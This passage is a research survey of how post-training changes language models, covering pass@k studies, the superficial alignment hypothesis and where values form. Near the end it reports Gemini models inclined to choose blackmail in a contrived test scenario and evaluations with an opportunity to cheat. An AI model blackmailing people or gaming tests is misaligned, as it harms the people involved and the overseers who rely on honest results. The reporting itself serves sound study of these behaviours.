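The pass@4 objective barely changes the target for the easy problem but sets a much higher one for the hardest. Training still has to sample a success first. Matrenok and colleagues also caution that a better pass@k doesn't prove that a model has found reasoning outside its original distribution.

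*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a related approach, called MaxRL, which maximises $\log p$ instead of $p$. The logarithm can be written as a sum over every number of attempts:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Each $(1-p)^k$ is the chance of failing $k$ times in a row, so MaxRL in effect trains for pass@1, pass@2 and so on together, with decreasing weight. This takes only a small code change. Ordinary policy gradient methods divide the contribution of the successful samples by the total number of samples, while MaxRL divides it by the number of successes, so a problem solved once in sixteen tries counts as much as one solved eight times.

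In one experiment, researchers trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K for 50 passes through the data. MaxRL reached a pass@1 of 33.2 per cent, compared with 29.3 per cent for GRPO, the standard method. The gap was far larger at pass@1,024, where MaxRL reached 83.4 per cent and GRPO 48.8 per cent. GRPO and another common method fell well below the starting model at large $k$, while MaxRL stayed above it for much of the run. This is good evidence that the severe narrowing seen in some runs depends on the training objective.

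The paper's evidence for new abilities is weaker. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately with GRPO and MaxRL, then drew 4,096 answers to each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems from the base model and both trained models. The base and GRPO models each solved 23 problems, and the MaxRL model solved 27, including three that neither of the others solved. On those three problems, 15 of the MaxRL model's 12,288 answers were correct. Blind guessing would produce about 12 correct answers on average, and 15 or more about a quarter of the time.

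The base model wasn't guessing evenly, because even guessing would almost certainly have produced these answers too. But if MaxRL preserves more variety in a model's answers, it also preserves more lucky guesses. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that the 15 solutions had much higher perplexity under the base model than the base model's own wrong answers did. A model's own text is bound to have low perplexity under that model, so wrong answers from the MaxRL model would have been a better comparison. Reading the reasoning in the 15 solutions would be an even better way to check whether they were lucky guesses.

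### Agents that search for information

Repeated sampling may be a poor substitute for training when a task takes several dependent steps. An agent that doesn't know who directed a film must look up the director before it can search for the director's nationality. If it can search only once per attempt, extra attempts help little.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore vary two limits, the number of attempts $k$ and the number of rounds of searching $T$, and call the measure PASS@(k,T). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, using either reinforcement learning or SFT on expert searches. They then tested it on 100 questions of each type, with 64 attempts and up to five rounds:

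| Questions solved out of 100 | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the starting model scored slightly higher with one attempt, at 36.3 per cent to 33.5, but the model trained with reinforcement learning pulled ahead as $k$ grew. This is the opposite of the pattern Yue and colleagues found. However, the trained model solved only five questions that the starting model missed, and missed one that it solved. If each model were equally likely to come out ahead on each of those six questions, a split at least that uneven would occur 22 per cent of the time. The evidence for an advantage over the SFT model is stronger, because the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the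 SFT model missed, and missed only one that the SFT model solved.

Zhai and colleagues say that the starting model could not have answered the new questions, however many attempts it had. Sixty-four failed attempts can't establish that, since the true success rate could still be several per cent. Their own explanation is that training shifted probability towards search strategies the model already used, and improved how it drew conclusions from what it found.

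*KARL* (2026), from the data company Databricks, reports larger gains in a more demanding setting. Its researchers trained GLM 4.5 Air to search millions of biomedical abstracts and write reports. After three rounds of training, the model's best of two reports scored higher on average than the starting model's best of sixteen. *KARL* describes this as solving problems in two attempts that the starting model can't solve in sixteen. But the score measures how many of the required facts a report contains, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean that any unsolved question became solved. The higher average does show that training achieved more than picking the best of sixteen reports from the starting model would have. Such graded scores also resemble preference rewards more closely than right-or-wrong checks do.

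A second result in *KARL* does count solved questions. The researchers trained another copy of the model on questions that need long searches, but left out any that the starting model had failed in all sixteen attempts. After training, the model solved 37.2 per cent of the omitted questions at least once in sixteen attempts. Some of these would have been solved on a second set of attempts without any training. A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a question on each attempt can easily fail sixteen times in a row, and it has a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next sixteen.

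Other measurements make it more likely that the agent learned something useful. When its history grows too long, the agent has to summarise it and carry on. Accuracy rose from 44 to 54 per cent when the trained model wrote these summaries and the untrained model did everything else. The untrained model also often ran out of its 200 permitted steps, and training shortened its searches, so part of the gain from training may come from finishing within the limit. That would be a real improvement under that limit, but not necessarily a new way of reasoning.

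### Combining known skills

Artificial tasks avoid many of these problems, because researchers can control what a model has learned and rule out guessing. In a 2025 experiment by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, models first learned individual functions such as $f$ and $g$, without examples that combined them. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to compute $f(g(x))$, and the skill of combining functions carried over to new settings. This is among the clearest evidence that training can do more than repeat what a model already does, because the researchers had withheld the procedure that the models learned.

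*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows that knowing individual operations is not always enough to solve problems that combine them. Qu used two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem combined two to four operations. A program checked every intermediate string as well as the answer, so success by luck was extremely unlikely.

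Qu gave three small models different kinds of supervised training, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each. The table gives pass@1 on new problems before and after reinforcement learning.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 5% → 31% | 55% → 98% |
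| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 19% → 87% | 96% → 99% |

In the second row, every model could carry out F and G almost perfectly, yet both Qwen models learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never sampled a complete solution. Gemma did just as badly on the test problems, but it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were enough for it to start learning.

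With 100 combined examples, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass@64 from 18 to 48 per cent, so the trained model solved many problems that the starting model hadn't solved in 64 attempts. With 300 examples, the same training began from a model whose pass@64 was already 89 per cent. Most of the improvement was then in pass@1, so training seemed mainly to make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

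Qu concludes that asking whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities makes no sense without specifying the starting model. A model that already samples complete solutions only needs to produce them more often. A model that knows the parts but rarely combines them may learn to combine them if it occasionally succeeds, while one that lacks a part will probably need demonstrations. However, testing the parts separately can be misleading. Models taught only one part, F, and then given 300 examples combining it with another, G, used G correctly in some solutions but almost never when asked for G alone.

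### What counts as a new ability

Much of the disagreement comes from different standards for "cannot". On the strictest standard, a model gains an ability only if its chance of success was exactly zero before training. Reinforcement learning almost never meets this standard, because the softmax gives every permitted response some probability. Pretraining doesn't meet it either, since a network with random weights also gives every correct proof a probability above zero. Because the standard implies that pretraining teaches a model nothing, it is of little use for deciding what reinforcement learning teaches.

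A model can be able to solve a problem in the strict sense but succeed too rarely to be useful to someone who needs the answer. If a model succeeds once in a billion attempts and each attempt takes 1,000 tokens, the first success takes about a trillion tokens on average. At a dollar per million tokens, that costs a million dollars, and someone still has to recognise the one correct answer among a billion. If training raises the success rate to one in two, the expected cost falls to a fifth of a cent.

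Training usually can't achieve such a rise if it depends on the model first solving that same problem. But the tests in this debate mostly use problems left out of training, so any improvement on them has to come from what the model learned from other problems.

Whether a skill counts as new also depends on the starting model. Yue and colleagues' maths comparisons used pretrained base models, Zhai and colleagues began with an assistant, and ProRL began with a model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. ProRL's starting model may already have had skills that a pretrained base model lacks.

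People also disagree about whether a new combination of old steps is a new ability. Zhai and colleagues call their result expansion because the trained agent solved more questions, and they attribute the gain to a reweighting of existing strategies. Yue and colleagues treat reweighting as evidence against new reasoning. Both descriptions can apply to the same model, because it can solve more problems by using strategies the base model already had.

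Other disagreements are about facts, and no choice of definition can resolve them because the studies report opposite results on the same measure. Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved fewer problems than their base models at large $k$, whereas models trained with MaxRL solved more in most of the reported tests, and Bansal and colleagues saw pass@32 rise when they trained early checkpoints directly. Differences in training objective, starting model and task probably explain the conflict, but few experiments have varied these one at a time while also checking the reasoning.

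## The superficial alignment hypothesis and its tests

The pass@k studies mostly compare a model before and after one stage of training, but a broader dispute concerns all the training after pretraining. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, including both SFT and RLHF.

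The hypothesis seems to explain why preference learning needs a competent starting policy, since training that only selects a format can't supply missing abilities. Whether this explanation holds depends on what "superficial" means, which researchers have measured in several ways.

### A thousand examples

If alignment mostly teaches a format, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, with no preference data. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, and the responses shared a helpful style.

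Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of the leading assistants of April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better 43 per cent of the time against GPT-4, 46 per cent against Claude, 58 per cent against Google's Bard and 65 per cent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer 57 per cent of the time. LIMA and DaVinci003 had different base models, so LIMA's result against DaVinci003 may be due to a better base and doesn't establish that preference learning is dispensable.

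The follow-up experiments are more informative. Training a smaller LLaMA on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of its answers, but filtering the examples for quality and style raised them by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 conversations to the original 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in multi-turn dialogue from 45 to 76 per cent. Thirty conversations can hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so it had probably learned most of that skill in pretraining.

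However, the workers recorded which answer they preferred, not whether it was correct. LIMA also gave safe answers to only six of ten prompts with malicious intent after training on 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests.

### Few changed words

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the effect of alignment in individual tokens. They had an assistant, Llama 2 7B Chat, write a reply by taking its most likely token at each step. At every position, they gave the base model the prompt and the reply so far, then recorded how it ranked the token the assistant chose next. If the assistant had begun its answer to the panicking speaker with "That sounds stressful. Do one", the base model would predict the next token from the request and those words, not from the request alone.

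Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7 per cent of the assistant's tokens were the base model's most likely token, and 92.2 per cent were among its three most likely. The rest were mostly words that set the tone or structure, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or that introduced a refusal. The two models differed most at the start of a reply and less as it went on. Two other assistants, trained with SFT but not RLHF, showed a similar pattern.

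These percentages understate the change. In a 200-token reply, 8 per cent is 16 tokens. If the base model gave each of those a probability of 5 per cent, its chance of producing all 16 would be less than one in $10^{20}$. The base model's coverage could still be adequate, since many other replies might be just as good. But agreement on most tokens doesn't establish that, because it was measured with the assistant's earlier tokens, including the unlikely ones, already in the context.

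Lin and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could replace training. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of a helpful assistant and three sample answers before each request, about 1,000 tokens in all. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the resulting answers out of five on each of six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Developer's own assistant |
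|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

With the prompt, the two stronger base models did better than their developers' assistants, while Llama 2 7B fell slightly short of its own. Lin and colleagues caution that maths, coding and agent tasks may still require training.

URIAL's three sample answers also imitate the style of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human preferences. URIAL therefore shows that a base model can adopt a popular style without further training, but not that developers could have discovered that style without collecting preferences, because the researchers already knew what to ask for.

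### Few changed weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, counted the weights that differed before and after training. They used "reinforcement learning" broadly, to include DPO and its relatives. In the released models they examined, these methods left 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights unchanged, whereas SFT left only 6 to 15 per cent. They then repeated a DPO run, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time, and got almost exactly the same model.

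This seems to make preference learning more superficial than SFT, but further comparisons suggest that the difference comes from the data. When Mukherjee and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own selected answers, about 90 per cent of the weights stayed the same. DPO left only about 7 per cent unchanged in Zephyr, whose preference pairs came from other models. Training apparently changes fewer weights when the responses already resemble the model's own. The ORPO result fits this explanation poorly, because 77 per cent of Mistral's weights stayed the same even though training began from the base model and used responses written by other models.

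The counts also depend on rounding. Developers usually run models with weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99 per cent of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99 per cent kept the same BF16 value. A weight $w$ has to move by roughly $|w|/256$ before its BF16 value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, or 26 times a typical update of 0.000003. Training software normally keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small updates can accumulate until they change the BF16 value.

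*The Path Not Taken* repeated the count with a test designed for BF16 and found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged, a wider range than Mukherjee and colleagues had reported. With a higher learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. The paper attributes only part of the sparsity to rounding, because five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, tended to change the same weights. It concludes that the pretrained network influences which weights visibly change.

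Even an accurate count of changed parameters would be a poor measure of how much a model had learned. Five per cent of an eight-billion-parameter model is still 400 million parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes were spread across nearly all the layers and had almost full rank, so they were not confined to a few directions.

### What changes inside the network

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model, less toxic, then examined the parts of the network that had produced the toxic language.

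Each layer of the network adds to $x$, the list of numbers that represents the text so far. Part of what a layer adds is

$$\sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are lists of weights. The function $f$ is close to zero unless $x \cdot k_i$ is positive, so $v_i$ has an effect only when the text matches the pattern $k_i$. Lee and colleagues found several $v_i$ that made insults and obscenities more likely.

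On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. It hardly changed the toxic vectors $v_i$, but made many tiny changes throughout the network that shifted $x$ away from the patterns $k_i$ that trigger them. Lowering $x \cdot k_i$ from 1 to 0, for example, switches $v_i$ off without altering it. Lee and colleagues could bring the toxic language back by reactivating these vectors.

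So DPO can change a model's behaviour without erasing what it learned in pretraining. The experiment is much weaker evidence about whether DPO can add an ability, because the training only discouraged something the model already did. GPT-2 medium is also very small by current standards.

An even simpler change can make a base model refuse harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave base models 330 harmful requests and began each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama 2 7B and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma 7B. Without this prefix, the developers' safety-trained versions gave harmful answers 0 and 2.1 per cent of the time, respectively. The base models could continue a refusal but did not start one often enough. Qi and colleagues also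 found that, on harmful text, the safety-trained models differed from their base versions far more over the first few tokens than over later ones.

Qi and colleagues explain this shallowness partly by what the model samples in RLHF. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never samples a reply that begins to comply, so RLHF rarely trains it to stop partway through one. SFT data rarely include such cases either, since people don't naturally write answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. When Qi and colleagues added such examples, training changed the model's behaviour further into the reply. The shallowness therefore came at least partly from the data and is not a fixed limit on what post-training can do.

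Venhoff and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about reasoning in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They used steering vectors, which are directions added to a network's internal representation to bring out a behaviour, such as checking an earlier step. They steered base models at about 12 per cent of tokens, without changing the weights, and closed up to 91 per cent of the gap in maths performance between them and models trained to reason. The base models could evidently carry out many of the necessary steps. Venhoff and colleagues say the later training teaches models when to take each step, which is also part of reasoning.

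### What more examples add

LIMA's evidence came mainly from open-ended prompts. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested models on tasks with objective scores: maths, coding, instruction following, and questions that require linking two facts. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, up to about 10,000. Performance kept rising, roughly as a power of the number of examples. They also sorted Llama 3 8B's wrong answers by type. Formatting errors fell little after the first 100 examples, but reasoning errors continued to fall.

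They then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths solutions. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of GSM8K problems and the maths copy solved 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4 per cent of the time and the maths copy's 0.24 per cent. Preference comparisons, which supplied most of the evidence for LIMA, can therefore miss a large difference in ability. A reward model that shared GPT-4o's preferences would have pushed training towards the less accurate answers.

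Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could add knowledge, using 100 news events that occurred after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. After fine-tuning on the events, the base model correctly answered 65 per cent of direct questions about them, but only 37 per cent of questions that combined an event with another fact. A copy first trained on two-step questions about older material correctly answered 81 per cent of the direct questions and 55 per cent of the combined ones. These results contradict the idea that models learn nothing new after pretraining, but they are consistent with the original hypothesis that models acquire their knowledge "almost entirely" during pretraining.

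The rising maths scores are harder to interpret because more examples might teach a model to reason better, or might make it apply its existing reasoning more reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both explanations. All their experiments used SFT, so they provide no direct evidence about how much preference learning adds.

Another objection is that a small change in a model can have a large effect. Suppose training changed Llama 2 7B only by making it open 95 per cent of its replies to harmful requests with Qi and colleagues' refusal phrase. The share of harmful answers would fall from 68.6 to about 5 per cent. The change to the network would be superficial, but it would matter to someone deciding whether to release the model.

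*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a formula for how such changes affect a model's chance of giving an acceptable reply. Each change to a token's probability is weighted by the chance of reaching that point in the text. Every reply has a first token, while any particular later passage occurs in only a few replies, which helps explain why changing the opening matters so much. The paper also found that after further fine-tuning had weakened a model's safety behaviour, a second round of safety training restored it faster than the first had established it, which shows that training can leave effects not visible in the model's current behaviour.

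### The length of the shortest program

Part of the disagreement arises because the hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that success with a superficial method shows only that some alignment is possible that way, not how much of alignment is superficial. The paper proposes a definition, under which anything a model can learn by retraining only its output layer is superficial, and finds that reasoning tasks need more.

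Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to single out the output layer. They measure superficiality by the length of a computer program. For a task $T$, a target performance $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the task complexity as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \big\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \big\}$$

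Here $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use the model, $\mathrm{len}(P)$ is its length in bits, and the score is its average performance on the task. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks would require a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

The program may contain a prompt, a set of examples and instructions to fine-tune on them, or a set of new weights. This puts the earlier kinds of evidence on a single scale. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compressed prompts and examples with the model itself and did not count standard software libraries toward the program's length. Prompts worked best when the program had to be very short, examples at medium lengths, and new weights when it could be long.

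A program of only 545 bytes (4,358 bits) brought OLMo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent on GSM8K, whereas none of the pretrained models tested exceeded 30 per cent without adaptation. A 499-byte program raised OLMo 3 7B's score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

Getting close to a model's best performance took far longer programs. OLMo 3 32B reached 78.4 per cent on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, around 275 times as long as the one that reached 72.2 per cent. SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes.

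These figures largely reconcile LIMA's findings with those of Raghavendra and colleagues. A few hundred bytes can bring out most of a model's performance on a task, while the last few points may require thousands of examples. Whether adaptation counts as superficial therefore depends on the performance required.

The measure also shows why the number of changed weights is misleading about how much training has added. Storing an update to all of SmolLM3's weights takes about three billion bits, even at one bit per weight. Storing the largest dataset in the study takes about 30 million bits, and a program can recreate the update by training on that dataset again.

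Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared different stages of training. With random weights, their best program for OLMo 3 7B reached 1.1 per cent on GSM8K. With the pretrained weights, the best program reached 67.6 per cent, but it was about five million bits long. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits brought almost no further improvement. This suggests that pretraining makes good performance possible, and that post-training lets a short program reach it. However, the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may exaggerate the effect.

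The measured lengths are only upper limits, because no general method can find the shortest program. The definition also sets no boundary between short and long programs, and it counts only the length of the finished program, not the work needed to find it.

### Whether the hypothesis implies a need for SFT

Finding the right behaviour is often the hard part of preference learning, because a behaviour that is easy to specify can still be almost impossible to reach by sampling. Clay and colleagues used reinforcement learning to try to make Qwen3-8B write a 68-character film quotation. A program could supply the quotation to the model in 544 bits plus a short instruction, so by the standard of task complexity, writing it is about as superficial as a task can be. Yet reinforcement learning failed until the researchers had fine-tuned the model on the quotation.

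In other cases, superficiality might make SFT unnecessary. If alignment only selects a format that the base model already uses occasionally, preference learning could select that format directly, provided it appears often enough in the samples. A prompt like URIAL's could make it appear more often without SFT. The hypothesis applies to both SFT and preference learning, so it doesn't imply that either must come first.

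Even if preference learning always failed without SFT, that would not confirm the hypothesis either. SFT might be necessary because it makes an existing format common, as the hypothesis suggests, or because it teaches skills that the base model lacks. For example, Qu's models that knew only one of the two string operations needed SFT to teach them a missing skill as well as a format.

Christiano and colleagues' robots learned to backflip from preference feedback without any pretrained abilities to bring out, so such feedback can evidently teach more than a format. If it mostly selects formats in language models, that is probably because pretraining has already taught them so much, not because comparisons can't teach anything else.

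LIMA's wording also leaves it unclear where values fit, since they are neither knowledge nor a format. The persona selection model, which describes post-training as choosing among characters learned in pretraining, extends a similar idea to values. Measuring task complexity can't show whether this extension is right. An instruction to put one company's interests ahead of the user's takes only a few words, so a short program could make a model act on that priority whether or not the model had shown any sign of it before.

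## Which training stage sets a model's values

A short instruction can make a model follow a priority, but developers want a model to have the right priorities without being told. Several groups have therefore tried to find out when in training a model's values form. If pretraining or SFT largely fixes them, the model that comes out of preference learning will have most of the starting policy's values. If preference learning can easily replace them, developers could start with any fluent model and instill the values at that stage.

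### Measuring values

Researchers infer a model's values from what it writes about contested questions, or from which of several described actions it chooses. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, used 550 questions on eleven topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each model wrote five answers to every question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. A model's value on topic $T$ is the average probability of each stance $s$:

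$$v_s(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}_T,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[p(s \mid x, y, T)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{X}_T$ is the set of questions on the topic, and $p$ is GPT-4o's estimate for answer $y$ to question $x$. If the average for opposing immigration rises from 0.1 to 0.4 during training, the model has drifted by 30 percentage points.

This measure captures positions but not the reasons behind them. A refusal to discuss immigration and a careful summary of each side both count as neutral. Multiple-choice questions avoid that ambiguity, but they force a model to choose even when it has no settled view. Neither method shows whether a model would act on its answer in a real task, or how easily a user could persuade it to change that answer.

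### The effect of ordinary training data

Bhatia and colleagues started with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models of three to eight billion parameters and measured their stances at intervals during training. For SFT they used either WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers generated by another OpenAI model. Neither dataset is designed to teach political views. Yet training on WildChat made the smaller Llama model's answers on immigration 38 points more neutral, and most of that change came in the first 9 per cent of training steps. Training on Alpaca barely changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

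These shifts reflect the data. Among the examples most similar to the test questions, 72 per cent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62 per cent were refusals. Models trained on WildChat therefore partly learned to decline to answer, which is a value only in a loose sense.

They then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO to the SFT models, using UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. On UltraFeedback, support changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

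| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Action on climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call the drift from preference learning minimal. That seems too strong for SimPO, which raised support for immigration by more than SFT on Alpaca had. Still, none of these changes is as large as the 38-point shift from WildChat.

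The preference data help explain why the changes were not larger. In most pairs from both datasets, the chosen and rejected responses expressed nearly the same stance and differed mainly in style, such as length or tone. In DPO, a value that both responses express largely cancels out. Weak drift on these datasets is therefore little evidence of what preference learning could do with pairs whose responses express different values.

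### Pairs with opposed values

To find out, Bhatia and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The chosen response was always the supporting one in one version of the dataset and the opposing one in the other. The table shows how many percentage points the smaller Llama model, after SFT on WildChat, moved towards the chosen stance. The last row averages all eleven topics.

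| Topic | PPO, support chosen | PPO, oppose chosen | DPO, support chosen | DPO, oppose chosen | SimPO, support chosen | SimPO, oppose chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0 | +8 | +53 | +46 | +15 | +2 |
| Abortion | -1 | +1 | +84 | +90 | +43 | 0 |
| Climate action | +5 | +4 | +44 | +57 | +24 | +2 |
| Death penalty | 0 | +14 | +30 | +81 | -1 | -1 |
| Average | 0 | +5 | +42 | +49 | +17 | +1 |

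Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the values set by SFT. They say DPO strongly amplifies a stance the model already tends to express but only partly installs one it does not. Their main example is immigration. The main text wrongly describes the 46-point change as a rise in support, but the appendix shows that opposition rose by 46 points while support fell by 6.

The other topics fit the conclusion about DPO less well. On abortion, opposition rose by 90 points, so it must have started at 10 per cent or below. In the opposite run, neutrality fell by 86 points and support rose by 84. DPO took a model that was nearly always neutral on abortion and made it argue for whichever side the chosen responses took. Averaged over all topics, the Llama model shifted more when the chosen responses expressed opposition than when they expressed support. The Qwen 3 4B results fit the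 conclusion better, with average shifts of 44 points towards support and 23 towards opposition.

The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO's training signal is strongest when the reference policy already finds the chosen response likely, but the DPO loss weights every pair equally at the start, however likely its responses. They also say that a smaller $\beta$ keeps DPO closer to the reference, and that their tests confirm this. But in the formula for the optimal policy, a smaller $\beta$ allows larger departures from the reference, as they themselves say when describing PPO. Each DPO gradient includes a factor of $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ can slow training, and a run that stops early might stay closer to the reference for that reason alone.

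The experiment also doesn't establish that PPO inherently preserves values. DPO's learning rate was twenty times as high as PPO's or SimPO's, which could account for much of the difference between the methods. PPO also had large effects on models whose SFT data came from Alpaca. When the chosen responses expressed opposition, opposition rose by an average of 36 points under PPO and 27 under DPO. These averages need some caution because the appendix lists identical changes for Llama and Qwen after Alpaca, and at least one set must be a copying error. But PPO changed the model's stances a great deal, whichever model the figures belong to.

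Differences in coverage might explain why PPO worked after Alpaca and not after WildChat. A model that has learned from WildChat to avoid taking sides rarely writes an answer that PPO can reinforce, whereas DPO trains directly on opinionated responses written by Qwen. Bhatia and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Replacing one value with another

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) later tested more directly whether a model's existing values limit what feedback can change. They used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained base models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, always starting with SFT because the models first had to learn to reply with an option number.

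Liu and colleagues made eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats rather than Republicans ranged from 0 to 99 per cent. They then tried to bring each version back to an even split. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture of the two parties' answers worked for all eleven. DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of the other party's answers to reach an even split. When training included GRPO, some versions never reached an even split, whatever the mixture.

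If a model gives the Republican answer in every sample, GRPO has no other answer to reinforce, whereas SFT supplies the missing answer directly. A starting policy is therefore competent for changing a value only if it sometimes expresses the desired value, and being fluent and following instructions is not enough.

Models with similar stance scores also differed in how easily a prompt could override their values. When Liu and colleagues prompted their models to disregard earlier instructions and give the other group's answer, models that had been neutral after both stages of training changed 58 per cent of the relevant answers. Models that had started out partisan and become neutral in the second stage changed only 5 to 7 per cent.

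### Gemini before and after reinforcement learning

Evidence from much larger models also points to SFT. In *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two kinds of model scored much the same on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task with an opportunity to cheat, as well as in a check for problem behaviours in responses to 50,000 user prompts.

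The researchers had not expected this, and they warn that it may not apply to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. They also say many of the problems their automated graders flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms. The comparison has no scores for the pretrained models without SFT, so it can't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. It also covers only Google's reinforcement learning. One reader of the post suggested that Google's safety training at that stage might be weak, which the results can't rule out.

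### Traits inherited from a teacher

SFT might also have passed on values that feedback had given to an earlier model. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind investigated odd traits of Gemini models after SFT, including doubt that the year was 2026 and a tendency to choose blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The team fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, changing only which model had written the answers. These two traits persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers and largely disappeared when other developers' models did. A third trait, expressing distress when a user repeatedly says that an answer is wrong, depended more on the choice of prompts than on which model answered them.

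Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect on the model's confusion about dates, but the confusion went away when the team kept the prompts and replaced Gemini's answers with the original OLMo ones. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. The model could evidently learn each trait from the rest of Gemini's answers.

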